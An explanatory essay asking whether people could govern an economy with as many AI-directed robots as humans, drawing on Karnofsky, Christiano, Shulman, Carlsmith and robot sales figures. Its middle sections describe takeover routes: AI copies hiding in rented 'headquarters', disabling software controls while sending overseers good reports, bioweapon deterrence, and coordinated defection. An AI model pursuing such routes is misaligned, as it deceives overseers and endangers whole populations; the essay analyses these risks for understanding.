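# Could people govern a world with as many robots as humans? The AI-saturated economy in arguments about AI risk

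## What the question asks

Some arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) involve a future world in which about ten billion robots work beside about ten billion people. The robots harvest crops, build houses, care for the sick and repair one another. AI systems schedule the factories, balance the power grids, monitor the cameras and control many of the weapons. People may be far richer in this world than they are now, but the question is whether they could still govern it.

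An AI-saturated economy is one in which AI directs most production, transport, monitoring and armed force, through machines that equal or outnumber people. The chatbot-centred view, by contrast, is the habit of judging AI risk by the answers a model gives in a conversation and what the user does with them. An AI system that runs a power grid can cause harm directly, while a chatbot's bad advice about the grid does harm only if somebody follows it.

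Most of the people in a world with as many robots as humans already exist, but almost none of the robots do. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) uses a United Nations projection of 8.23 billion people in 2025 and 9.66 billion in 2050, and an estimate of roughly 10,000 humanoid robots in 2025. It also notes that about 1.7 billion motor vehicles were on the roads in 2023, so the world has already built complicated machines by the billion.

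### Where the picture comes from

This picture comes from several sources. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a humanoid robot, has prominently predicted that such robots will outnumber people. Prakash (2023), in *Elon Musk says that A.I. ‘humanoid robots’ will eventually outnumber people*, reported that he also doubts the word "economy" would keep a clear meaning at that point. IBTimes UK's *'More Robots Than People'* quotes the hopeful version he gave in January 2026, in which robots build so many more robots that they "saturate all human needs". Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives an economist's argument that robots will proliferate once AI can do people's cognitive work.

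The worry comes from other writers. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky expects people to put huge numbers of AI systems to work throughout the economy because it is profitable, and perhaps to give them control of many robots and weapons. The research organisation RAND is more moderate. It judges that the benefits of advanced robots will probably outweigh the risks in many settings, but that combining agile robots with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could introduce serious weaknesses into whole systems.

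Brian Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014) comes close to this question. It suggests that AI will resemble the economy more than a robot, with many software systems in many places that are powerful together but don't form a single actor. Tomasik adds that this doesn't guarantee human control, since economic growth has often run ahead of anyone's control. In a passage on "intelligent robots in your backyard", he also expects a wide assortment of animal-like and plant-like robots to appear well before AI reaches human level. That passage is about the likeness between animals and machines, and doesn't discuss robots outnumbering people or who would govern them.

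The question also has an ordinary policy version. In 2022 Seng Boon Lim, a researcher on smart cities, published an article in EastMojo about governing a world of 250 million robots. His concerns are privacy, product safety, cyberattacks and liability. He wants robots to have off-switches and wants people to be able to find out who is responsible for any given robot. He sets aside a seizure of power by robots as film material because, he says, nobody designs them for it. His figures need caution because the article calls these machines humanoid robots, which cannot be right in any strict sense if the world had about 10,000 humanoids in 2025.

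### Terms

ISO (2025), the international standards body, defines a robot in its draft robotics vocabulary as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy". This means a machine with powered parts that runs a program and can move about or handle things partly on its own. The robot includes its control system. ISO classes an arm that a person steers from a distance as a "robotic device", not a robot.

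ISO defines a humanoid robot as one with a body, a head and limbs that looks and moves like a human. A robot that only waves at customers in a shop may meet this definition, but it replaces very little labour. The arguments about an AI-saturated economy require a stricter definition, under which a humanoid is a general-purpose robot with a roughly human body plan that can use tools, stairs and vehicles made for people.

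An AI-linked machine is any physical device whose actions an AI system chooses or steers, such as a robot, a vehicle, a drone, a factory line or a network of sensors. The category includes devices that are not robots, such as an AI-directed camera network, which moves nothing, and excludes robots that no AI controls, such as a welding robot that repeats one fixed program.

A software agent is an AI system that acts in computer systems over many steps without a person approving each one. It may order parts, move money or send instructions to AI-linked machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, defines "AI agent" similarly in its glossary, with emphasis on the pursuit of goals with little or no human oversight.

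An AI system is aligned if it pursues the aims its developers or users intend. According to the same glossary, the relevant intentions may also be those of a particular community or of society as a whole. Whose intentions the system follows matters a great deal when machines carry weapons. Robot soldiers that do exactly what their general intends are aligned with the general, but the population may still have no say in what they do.

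AI takeover means AI systems gaining control over human society against people's will. It is narrower than what the *International AI Safety Report* calls a loss of control scenario, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. A runaway system could do great damage without ruling anyone, and that would not be a takeover. It would also not be an AI takeover if a small group used obedient machines to rule everyone.

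### What counts as governable

The US Department of Defense defined "governable" in 2020 as one of its principles for AI. Under this principle, the department will build systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and will keep the ability to disengage or deactivate those that misbehave. This engineering standard covers the machine and assumes that the chain of command above it is legitimate. That assumption is reasonable for a department under an elected government, but the standard is not enough for a whole society.

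In The Independent's *Parliament must listen to the people outside*, the British Labour politician Tony Benn listed five questions to put to any powerful person: what power they have, where they got it, in whose interests they use it, to whom they answer, and "how can we get rid of you?" He was thinking of media owners, multinational companies and international bodies, not robots, but the defence principle leaves out his last question.

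The working definition used from this point on joins the two. A world is governable if people can

1. find out what the machines do;
2. set the machines' aims by a lawful process;
3. stop or correct the machines at a bearable cost;
4. remove whoever commands them.

"People" here means a population acting through its institutions. Each test can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and no existing country meets all of them fully. For example, citizens do not know everything their armed forces do, and removing a government can take years.

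The words "at a bearable cost" matter because almost every machine can be switched off, but a city that switches off its water pumps to fix a software fault has replaced one emergency with another. The test does not require a person to approve every action, an arrangement known as having a human in the loop. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* recounts that the board advising the Pentagon on its principles conceded that scale, time and cost rule this out as a general practice. The board recommended systems that disengage automatically when they begin to go off course. That may well be sensible engineering, but somebody still has to decide what "off course" means and check that the automatic stop works.

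### Four quantities behind the head count

Talk of "ten billion robots" tends to run together four quantities that can vary separately.

The question is partly about how many machines there are. Numerical parity is the point at which there are as many working humanoid robots as living people. In Zaccone and colleagues' model, parity does not imply that robots have political power or goals of their own, or that they displace people. The count excludes software agents, industrial robot arms, self-driving vehicles and every specialised machine without a human form.

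Another is how much the machines decide on their own. ISO describes autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks based on sensing and current state, "without human intervention". A thousand machines that wait for an order before each movement need about a thousand attentive people. If the machines can work for a week from one instruction, they may need only a handful of people, who will see very little of what the machines do between instructions.

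The number of independent controllers is harder to observe from the outside. An independent controller is a person or organisation that can change the machines' goals without anyone else's permission. Ownership is a poor guide to this number. If a hundred million households own robots that all accept software updates from one manufacturer, there are a hundred million owners but, for many purposes, one controller. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho treats concentration as the central danger and explores the possibility that AGI radically concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions. He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome severe enough to study, and allows that AI may instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

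Finally, machines may or may not need people. Self-sufficient AI is AI with enough physical infrastructure to maintain and expand itself without human labour. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* discusses this prospect directly. Self-sufficiency is different from parity. Zaccone and colleagues use separate terms in their equations for ordinary manufacturing and for robots that help to build robots, and the second term has its own threshold for self-sustaining growth. A robot population could cross that threshold while still small or remain below it even when very large.

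### Four worlds

A thought experiment shows how much depends on the last three quantities. Each of the following worlds has ten billion people.

| World | Machines | What they decide alone | Independent controllers | Need for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many owners | Ten billion single-purpose machines | Details of one narrow task | Millions | Yes |
| One company | Ten billion general-purpose robots running one company's model | Most physical work | One | Yes, for parts, power and repair |
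| Self-building | The same ten billion robots | Most physical work, including making robots | One | No |
| Software only | No robots, billions of software agents | Most computer work | Many, at least on paper | Yes, for everything physical |

The many-owners world is full of floor cleaners, fruit pickers, delivery carts and dishwashing arms. It contains more machines than any country has ever had to regulate, but they can be regulated much as cars are, through registration, safety standards, insurance, recalls, and fines for owners who break the rules. Inspectors can find out what a fruit picker does by watching it pick fruit. Legislatures set limits on how it is used, and stopping one model or one owner's fleet leaves the rest working. No one controls all the machines, so removing any one controller would not shake society. The weak point is hidden dependence on a shared chip or network.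 If most of the machines have such a dependence, a single fault could halt them together, and having millions of seemingly separate controllers would offer little protection. Otherwise, this world is about as governable as the present one. It has also not reached numerical parity, because none of its ten billion machines is a humanoid.

In the one-company world, a single trained model directs every robot. An inspector with full access has one model to study instead of thousands, and one update can correct a fault in every robot overnight. But the inspector depends on the company for that access, and the same update channel can spread a fault or a hostile instruction just as fast. Stopping the robots also means stopping harvests, hospitals and deliveries all at once. Whether people can set the robots' aims depends on whether courts and parliaments can bind the company. With the same robots,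 it could be a well-regulated public utility or a private dictatorship. The test of removal is decisive here. A court may order the company's directors to step down, but if the machines that guard the offices and supply the court's own building obey those directors, the order will take effect only if the directors choose to comply.

People in that world keep some leverage because they mine, generate power, make spare parts and carry out repairs, and they could refuse to. In the self-building world they lose that leverage. They might not notice until something goes wrong, since the robots and the company are the same and a lawful, well-meaning controller would remain so. But robots that ignore a stop command no longer break down for lack of parts, and a commander who refuses to leave no longer fears a strike. People could then correct the problem only if the machines obeyed, or by using force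 that does not depend on them. The number of robots also need not stay at ten billion. Because self-sufficient robots don't need human labor, ten million of them under one command could be harder to govern than ten billion that need a human mechanic every month, at least once they could defend their mines and power stations.

The software-only world has no robots, but Karnofsky argues that it could still be dangerous. Whoever trains the first AI system with roughly human ability could, he argues, reuse the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That equals 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to rent more computers and grow into the billions. He argues that unplugging the servers might not stop them, because they could recruit human allies, rent property through them, or hide their activity inside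 a company's own machines. Nor, in his view, would it help to have many companies nominally in control of the agents if the agents coordinated with one another.

That argument assumes hostile, coordinated AI, so it can show only that a world of software agents would be ungovernable if the agents were badly misaligned and able to act together. It also gives too little weight to the agents' physical dependence on people. Tomasik observes in an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk that simple AI systems will long rely on the human economy for electricity, cooling, buildings and security guards. Without robots, the same is true of clever ones.

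Tomasik also describes a milder way the same difficulty could arise. In one hypothetical timeline, some people own dozens of digital assistants, plus others that help oversee them, and courts hold the owners liable for mistakes. The assistants mostly protect their owners' interests, but events eventually move too fast for people to take part. Although no assistant rebels and each has a legally responsible owner, this world fails the simplest test, which is whether people can follow what their machines are doing.

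Across the four worlds, then, the number of robots is a poor predictor of whether people could govern. The many-owners and one-company worlds have the same number of robots but very different prospects for removing a bad commander. The one-company and self-building worlds have the same number of robots and the same ownership, but only in the one-company world could people cut off the robots' supply of parts. The number still matters, mainly because the more work robots do, the more a society loses by switching them off and the more each human supervisor has to watch.

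## How the risk argument changes when AI runs machines

### The conversation as the unit of risk

The chatbot-centred view of AI risk focuses on conversations. A person types a request, a model answers, and the person decides what to do with the answer. The answer may be harmful because it is wrong, as with bad medical advice, or because it is correct, as with instructions for making a poison. A model may also persuade people of falsehoods, or lonely users may come to depend on it. Developers respond by training models to refuse some requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and writing rules about content.

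This approach is sensible for a system that only talks. A person can check the model's answer or ignore it before it affects the world. Conversations are also easy to record, so a tester can send a model thousands of dangerous requests and count the refusals. And talk can have large effects. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes how large numbers of users demanded ChatGPT-4o back after OpenAI switched it off, and how a language model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist.

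Controlling what an AI says stops working as a safeguard when no person stands between its output and the physical world. Suppose an AI system routes a country's grain lorries. Nobody asks it for anything harmful, and each instruction it sends to a driverless lorry would pass any content filter, yet together the instructions could leave a city short of bread. Refusal is no safeguard either, because the lorries stop if the system refuses to route them, whereas a chatbot's refusal leaves the world as it was. Content rules also don't settle who can switch off a supply chain without causing hunger, or who commands a fleet of machines, so a model could pass every conversational test while obeying an owner who is assembling a private army.

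The difference has led to one misreading. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, warned in *What failure looks like* (2019) about AI systems that seek to expand their "influence". A Vox article by Dylan Matthews took him to mean machines that are very good at influencing people. In the comments on the essay, Carl Shulman, who studies the long-run effects of AI, objected that the danger was a growth in power and numbers, which "can look like robot armies taking control". Christiano agreed that the word probably gave people the wrong idea, since he had counted control of the military as a central example of influence.

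An AI system can act on the physical world without having a body. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes "powerful AI" as more than a "smart thing you talk to". Such a system would work alone for days or weeks, order materials, direct experiments, and control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. *The AI industrial explosion part 5* makes a related point about discussions of AGI, which concentrate on thinking and leave out bodies. This is a sensible way to isolate the concept, but it is no reason to suppose that AGI could not run a factory.

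### The argument in steps

The following argument is a reconstruction. It joins claims that several writers make separately, and none of them states it in this form.

1. AI-directed machines rival people in number and in output.
2. The machines can run, repair and replace themselves without human labour.
3. People can inspect only a small share of what the machines do.
4. The machines hold most of the means of force.
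5. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and obedience.

Therefore human control rests on the machines' dispositions, meaning what they tend to do when nobody can compel them, and on whoever commands them.

Under most of the premises, people lose one of their ways of correcting powerful organisations. Miners and mechanics can strike, but a strike has no force if machines can do the mining and repairs without them. Inspectors can catch a fault early only if they see enough of the work. Police can enforce a court order against a company unless the company's machines outgun them. A government that needs taxpayers has a reason to listen to them, but it has less reason when machines produce the revenue. The number of robots matters less than the other premises, because having as many robots as humans does not by itself deprive people of strikes, courts or armies.

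The premises don't imply that the machines will revolt, and if they obey, the danger lies with whoever commands them. In his list of risks, Amodei separates the danger that a "country" of AI systems might be hostile from the danger that a dictator or a company might use an obedient one to dominate the world.

Christiano gives the fullest description of an AI-saturated economy in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to other researchers. He imagines AI systems that design and run factories, warehouses and data centres, operate robots, write most computer code, handle complicated lawsuits and make most financial trades. They would also fight any war. People who still act in these areas do so with AI advice. Because events move fast and few people understand them, AI systems do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, including ordinary law enforcement.

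Even in Christiano's optimistic futures, AI systems could eventually take over if they all acted together, and he does not regard this as the controversial part. In those futures, though, people wait to reach that point until they have good reason to believe the systems would not try. An audience member asked whether the world was already in this position, since a long power grid failure would kill a great many people. Christiano replied that he meant a particular class of advanced AI systems, and that people would probably be all right if every system trained with present methods turned on humanity at once.

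In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety, Christiano explained why the position would be hard to leave. Once people have delegated their work to 100 billion AI "employees", they have no other way to get it done, and the employees could stop them from taking it back. The numbered premises leave out this dependence on machines, since the premise about labour concerns machines that no longer need people. Either condition could hold without the other, but people would have the least control if both held.

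### Karnofsky's population of copies

Karnofsky's Cold Takes post also gives the arithmetic behind his figure of several hundred million copies. He asks the reader to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, then asks who would win. He leaves the reasons for such hostility to other essays. Each AI system in his example has roughly the abilities of a person working remotely from a computer, not those of a genius.

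He takes his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which forecasts how much computing power such a system would require. He supposes that if the system arrives around 2036, training it takes about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or about 300 million years. The computing power that trained the system could therefore run some 300 million copies for a year, in a world with about 5 billion people of working age. The copies would outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than 100 to 1.

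The result depends on training taking vastly more computing power than running a copy. If each copy took ten times as much computing power to run but training took no more, there would be about 30 million copies, under 1 per cent of the working-age population. Karnofsky notes that the report's central assumptions, which also increase the computing power needed for training, would push his figure up. The calculation also assumes that the developer can keep using, or afford to rent, as much computing power as the training took. A company that had spent all its money on training would have to raise more first, though it would presumably find investors quickly.

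To show why such a population would be dangerous, he compares it to a huge and fast-growing group of highly skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. The comparison helps counter the intuition that an enemy must be physically near to be dangerous. But it hides an advantage people would have, which is that the copies would run on Earth, in data centres that people can find and cut off.

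Karnofsky tries to close that gap by suggesting that the copies could rent property through human allies. He calls such a place an "AI headquarters", where AI systems could run servers and build equipment without the authorities noticing anything unusual. It would grow by earning money and buying more computers and factories. By the time its purpose became clear, it might be able to do enough damage that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries today.

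He answers the objection that AI systems lack bodies by saying they could recruit people, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and make money through research and trading. Amodei calls this objection the best possible counterargument to his own worry, and gives much the same answer. AI systems could take over existing machines such as self-driving cars, or speed up robotics research and build a fleet of robots. He adds that people already do a lot on behalf of people they have never met. Fortune (2026), reporting on the essay, singled out the robot army as the route that would remain if people refused to obey the AI systems.

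These replies show that an AI system without a body could begin to act in the world, but they give weaker support to the claim that it could win. The people it hires could reveal its plans, back out or change sides, and a building it rents needs electricity that somebody else supplies. These difficulties are easiest to overcome if AI systems already operate large numbers of cars, robots and military drones, as Karnofsky expects. His calculation does not require robots, but the ending of his scenario is much more plausible with them.

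Karnofsky also considers whether people would notice the danger in time. He points out that civil wars and revolutions have warning signs too, yet people still start fighting quickly once they see a chance of success. But rebels usually share a grievance, and Karnofsky says only that AI systems would have many ways to coordinate, such as emailing each other, which would not give them a common aim.

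### Christiano's two failure stories

Christiano's *What failure looks like*, which has two parts, comes closer to explaining how things could go wrong in a world that nobody meant to make dangerous.

The story in Part I starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. It is easier to persuade someone than to help them find out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime. Machine learning works by trying many strategies and keeping those that score well, so it will widen the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goals. People will use measures such as profit or reported safety as stand-ins for what they care about, and for a while they will correct those measures when they go wrong.

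Then the corrections become too complicated for unaided human reasoning. Companies still make profits, but increasingly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces keep the public feeling safe by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. Investors own shares in ever richer companies and try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers mislead them about whether anything has changed. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. People do get richer for some time, so there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". Later writers developed a similar worry, called gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as institutions stop needing them.

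Part II is about systems that seek influence. Training tries out a vast number of behaviours and keeps the ones that perform well. A system that wanted influence would perform well, because pleasing its developers is a good way to get it. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such systems. Many different goals would give a system a reason to seek influence, which makes influence-seekers more likely. But training changes a system gradually, and may settle it into roughly the right behaviour before it is clever enough to scheme. If influence-seekers survived training, giving more power to systems that seem nice would only reward them for appearing that way.

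Influence-seeking systems would make themselves useful for a long time. The danger comes when society could no longer recover from a correlated failure, in which many automated systems fail together because they share software, an operator, a network or a trigger. Christiano expects the breakdown during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems malfunction, which makes conditions stranger for the rest and causes more of them to fail, and frightened people make it worse. Afterwards the influence-seeking systems remain, and people probably cannot get rid of them. He also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders issue an order and find it ignored.

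The alignment researcher Richard Ngo objected in the comments that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have a reason to police one another. He noted that every national leader could launch a coup on the same day, and the world might not recover, but that this does not make it likely. Wei Dai, another commenter, answered that such things can happen without much planning, as when many Chinese military commanders became warlords in the early twentieth century. Ngo still thought the risk depended on whether the systems could coordinate, which he expected to be difficult for systems about as powerful as today's companies and fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries.

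Christiano's talk explains coordination more carefully. While takeover is impossible, every system behaves well, because people or other AI systems would stop any system that rebelled alone. Once the systems could succeed together, each has reason to rebel only if it expects the others to join. There are then two stable situations: either all of them cooperate with people or none does. A war or a few visible defections could push the world from one to the other. The easier a joint takeover would be, the smaller the push required.

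Punishing small misbehaviour may not prevent this. If a system disables a server and its developers train it not to, it may learn to behave, or it may learn to misbehave only when nobody could punish it afterwards. Christiano says he does not know which it would learn. He puts the chance of such failures in the tens of per cent, and in the comments on the 2019 essay he gives his median expectation, which is that people will solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

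Part I could happen in an economy with hardly any robots if AI made most of the decisions in companies and governments. Part II depends much more on saturation, because a correlated failure is beyond recovery only if people can no longer feed themselves or keep order without the machines. Whether people would be that dependent is an empirical question, and the essay asserts that they would be without measuring it.

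### Whether a superintelligence would wait

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the assumption that AI must spread through the economy before it can take over. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, they argue that the need for a civilisation is an intuition about people that may not carry over to AI. Training a new human worker takes decades, while a company can copy a trained AI system onto every computer it has. They estimate that about 200,000 instances of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025, roughly the population of a small nation, but they put little weight on the figure because one instance is not much like one person.

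A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, could "piggyback on human infrastructure". It would use the computers and industrial machines that people had already built. It could use existing robots to build better robot factories, or existing DNA synthesis laboratories to make its own biotechnology, until it no longer needed people. An AI system would start with the industrial civilisation that humans, beginning on the savannah, had to build from nothing. The companion page on digital AI suggests that a superintelligence might not even need robots, only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

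If this is right, counting robots is a poor way to judge the danger, and the world could become ungovernable while people still did almost all physical work. But the argument depends heavily on the intelligence it assumes. It leaves open which inventions would let a handful of assistants do the work of an industrial base, and how long the necessary experiments would take.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* suggests asking what a billion AI systems at the level of top human experts could build, and how quickly, instead of guessing what an unimaginably clever mind could do. If they could build molecular nanotechnology (machines that assemble things molecule by molecule) within a few years, a billion cleverer systems surely could too. If they probably could not, the disagreement narrows to what the extra intelligence would add. This is a better test than the analogy with the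 savannah, because engineers and biologists can argue about it in detail.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo takes a position in between. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he expects that superintelligent AI will at some point be limited by its inability to act directly in the physical world. He expects it to then put resources into robotics and create a robot economy within months, for instance by converting car factories, as governments have converted factories in wartime. On this view, the AI system needs machines, but they need not exist when it becomes superintelligent. Even Yudkowsky and Soares allow that the number of robots makes some difference, since *If Anyone Builds It* notes that the longer AI takes to become smart, the more robots there will be for it to control.

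### Why robots would come late in a takeover

In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman argues that people would have lost long before robots started shooting them, which is where films about AI usually begin. Developers would punish and retrain any AI system they caught piloting a robot to shoot someone, so such behaviour could continue only if something had already disabled the punishment.

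The controls on an AI model are programs that adjust it in response to feedback, inspect its internal workings and limit what it does on the internet. An AI system that could break into the computers it ran on, or that had helped to design them, could turn these controls off while its developers still received good reports. Shulman advises watching the software controls above all, because people could lose them without noticing.

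What happens depends on when the AI systems act. Early on they have great intellectual resources and few physical ones, so they would favour methods that need knowledge more than equipment. They could steal money and pay people to carry out tasks, though Shulman concedes that tens of billions of stolen dollars would not be enough to build a national army. He worries more about biological weapons, since designing a pathogen takes less equipment than enriching uranium. An AI system with such a weapon could deter governments from destroying its servers. It could also offer advanced technology to countries that had fallen behind, in exchange for factories and protection. Shulman compares this to the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire, in which local allies did most of the fighting.

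If the AI systems wait, rival governments afraid of falling behind build a robot industry and a largely automated military for them. The takeover may then consist of the military disobeying an order. Patel objected that nobody would be naive enough to give one AI system control over every robot. Shulman answered that in this scenario AI systems have already designed the robots' software to be vulnerable, so another layer of approval would not help. He says some AI systems might still move early because newer models might replace them or somebody might discover their intentions.

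This order of events makes the number of armed robots a late and rather poor warning sign. A country with many robots and sound software would be in a better position than one with few robots and compromised software. But robots change how a takeover ends. An AI system that controls an automated army can stop obeying people, while one without robots must threaten people or keep them as allies, both of which are risky.

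Christiano and Shulman disagreed slightly about this in their exchange under the 2019 essay. Shulman wanted readers to understand that by then any army that mattered would be robotic. Christiano thought failure would come before a robot army could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to fail than by losing a clean war. He worried that stressing this earlier failure would make unity and stability look like a solution, when they would only buy time. He added that stressing the robot army could also mislead readers, since people would be in trouble with or without one.

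### When takeover is not easy

All these accounts of takeover depend on AI systems choosing to attempt it. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists what such a choice requires. First, the system must be able to make plans, act on them and stick to them, and takeover must be among the plans it considers. It must also care about outcomes in the world, over a long enough period for a takeover to succeed and be of use.

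Even then, takeover has to be the better option by the system's own standards. Carlsmith names five things that bear on this:

- how satisfied the system is with its best alternative that does not involve takeover;
- how much it values the world that a successful takeover would bring, which he calls ambition;
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing, which he calls inhibition;
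- how likely it thinks success is;
- how bad a failed attempt would be.

A simple formula shows how they interact. Let *B* be the value of the best peaceful alternative, *S* the value of a successful takeover after subtracting the inhibitions, *F* the value of a failed attempt, and *p* the chance of success. A system that weighs its options in this way attempts a takeover only if

*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *B*.

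If *S* is 100, *B* is 90 and *F* is 0, the system needs a better than 90 per cent chance of success to prefer trying to take over. If people can make the peaceful alternative worth 99 to it, it needs a better than 99 per cent chance. But when success is practically certain, the value of failure hardly matters, and even the slightest preference for ruling the world over the peaceful alternative is enough.

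Carlsmith's main claim is that the classic arguments for AI takeover risk, such as Yudkowsky's, implicitly assume this last case, in which an AI system is so capable that it could take over very easily and in many different ways. Such a system can usually find a route that its inhibitions don't block. If takeover is difficult, or possible only by a few routes such as hacking data centres or lying to people, a moderate aversion to hacking or lying may be enough to prevent it. He does not conclude that the risk is small, since extremely capable systems may still come later. But weaker systems would come first, and people could use them to make the later ones safer.

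An AI-saturated economy changes most of the terms in the formula. A takeover attempt is more likely to succeed because the machines are already in place and some of them carry weapons. The prize may also be better. Carlsmith points out that someone who would gladly accept a peaceful, flourishing kingdom may not want one that they must first destroy with nuclear weapons. An AI system that seized a working robot economy would get it intact, while one that had to kill the people who ran the power stations would be left with a ruined economy. A failed attempt may also have milder consequences for the AI system if people cannot switch the machines off without going hungry.

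AI saturation can also make a takeover attempt less attractive. If many different AI systems run the economy, a takeover needs their cooperation, and each would have to share the gains with others whose goals differ. Carlsmith considers such joint takeovers a neglected part of the argument. Whether saturation makes an attempt more attractive overall therefore depends partly on how alike the systems are. Dividing the gains could cause serious conflict among machines from a hundred rival developers, but perhaps none among ten billion machines that run copies of one model.

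### Which premises each account needs

| Account | What it takes from the saturated economy | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes (Karnofsky) | AI copies that rival people in number and escape close inspection; robots and weapons by the end | Hostile AI systems that act together |
| *What failure looks like*, Part I | AI decisions that people can no longer follow | Measurable goals that drift away from what people want |
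| *What failure looks like*, Part II | Deep dependence on machines, little inspection, automated force in the quieter version | AI systems that seek influence; failures that spread |
| If Anyone Builds It (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Nothing at the start | Superintelligence with aims that conflict with people's |
| Patel (Shulman), early takeover | Nothing at the start | Compromised software controls; weapons or bargains that need little equipment |
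| Patel (Shulman), late takeover | A robot industry and an automated military | Compromised software controls |

None of these accounts uses all five premises. None of the takeover stories depends on the claim that institutions serve people because they need them. That claim matters mainly in scenarios where people slowly lose influence, or where a human ruler no longer depends on the public.

Saturation is not necessary for AI takeover if a superintelligence can do what Yudkowsky and Soares expect, or if the early methods that Shulman describes would work. Nobody has shown that either is the case, and both require the AI system to do more than it would in a late takeover, in which people supply the factories and the army. Saturation is also not sufficient for takeover, because machines that run everything but don't seek to rule leave people in charge, provided that the people who command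 the machines are willing to share power and eventually give it up.

Having AI run machines makes the risk much greater. It lowers the level of ability at which misaligned AI systems could win, and leaves people with fewer ways to recover from a mistake. It also comes close to being all that a human commander would need to seize power, because obedient machines would give him labour and soldiers without anyone's consent.

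Karnofsky thinks a world that held back from running many AI systems could be even more dangerous, because the first one to escape would have plenty of spare computers to copy itself onto. That may be true if the computers exist anyway and are badly protected. But it does not count against restraint in building or arming robots, because building fewer robots does not leave more computers idle.

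## When robots could equal people in number

AI-directed machines do not rival people in number or output today, so the first premise of the risk argument is a forecast. Unlike the other premises, it can be checked against production figures, because manufacturers and trade bodies count the machines sold.

### The machines in use now

*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a September 2026 press release from the International Federation of Robotics, puts the number of working industrial robots at 5 million in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier. The federation uses ISO's definition of an industrial robot, an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator", which in practice usually means an arm fixed to a factory floor. The count leaves out robotaxis, drones and networked cameras, and includes many arms that are not AI-linked.

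The federation counted humanoids for the first time in 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, manufacturers sold about 7,000 of them in 2025 for industrial and professional use. To qualify, a robot must look human and work autonomously in places designed for people, but it doesn't need legs. The figure excludes consumer and military humanoids. Notimérica's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, which reproduces another federation press release, specifies full-size machines taller than 140 centimetres. It adds that most current uses are specialised and often need a person to steer the robot remotely, which fits poorly with the requirement of autonomy.

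| Machines | Number | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | About 1.7 billion in use in 2023 | All except motorcycles |
| Consumer robots | 34.2 million sales in 2025 | Mostly household machines |
| Industrial robots | About 5 million in use in 2025 | Programmable factory manipulators |
| Professional service robots | Almost 250,000 sales in 2025 | Mainly delivery, hospitality and cleaning machines, from a sample of 238 suppliers |
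| Humanoid robots | About 7,000 sales in 2025 | Full-size models for industrial and professional use |

Households bought nearly seven times as many robots in one year as all the world's factories have in use. Factories still have far more human workers than robots. The International Federation of Robotics gives a world average of 152 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, and South Korea, which has the highest density, has 1,066.

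Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*, a Bulgarian summary of the industrial data, gives more exact figures of 5.08 million robots in use and nearly 603,000 new installations. The stock grew by 9 per cent, or about 420,000, so roughly 180,000 of the new robots offset old ones that dropped out of the count. At 9 per cent a year, the stock would take 88 years to grow from five million to ten billion. Parity within this century therefore requires much faster growth or a different kind of robot, and the forecasts for humanoids assume both.

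### How the parity model works

Zaccone and colleagues count humanoids that are working, deployed, and general-purpose enough to be treated as individual units. Rhein-Zeitung's *Wann gibt es mehr menschenähnliche Roboter als Menschen?*, a news agency report of November 2026, notes that nobody had independently reviewed the preprint and that it doesn't say exactly what makes a robot humanoid. The second criticism is fair, since a robot with wheels and two arms may or may not qualify, and there could one day be billions of them.

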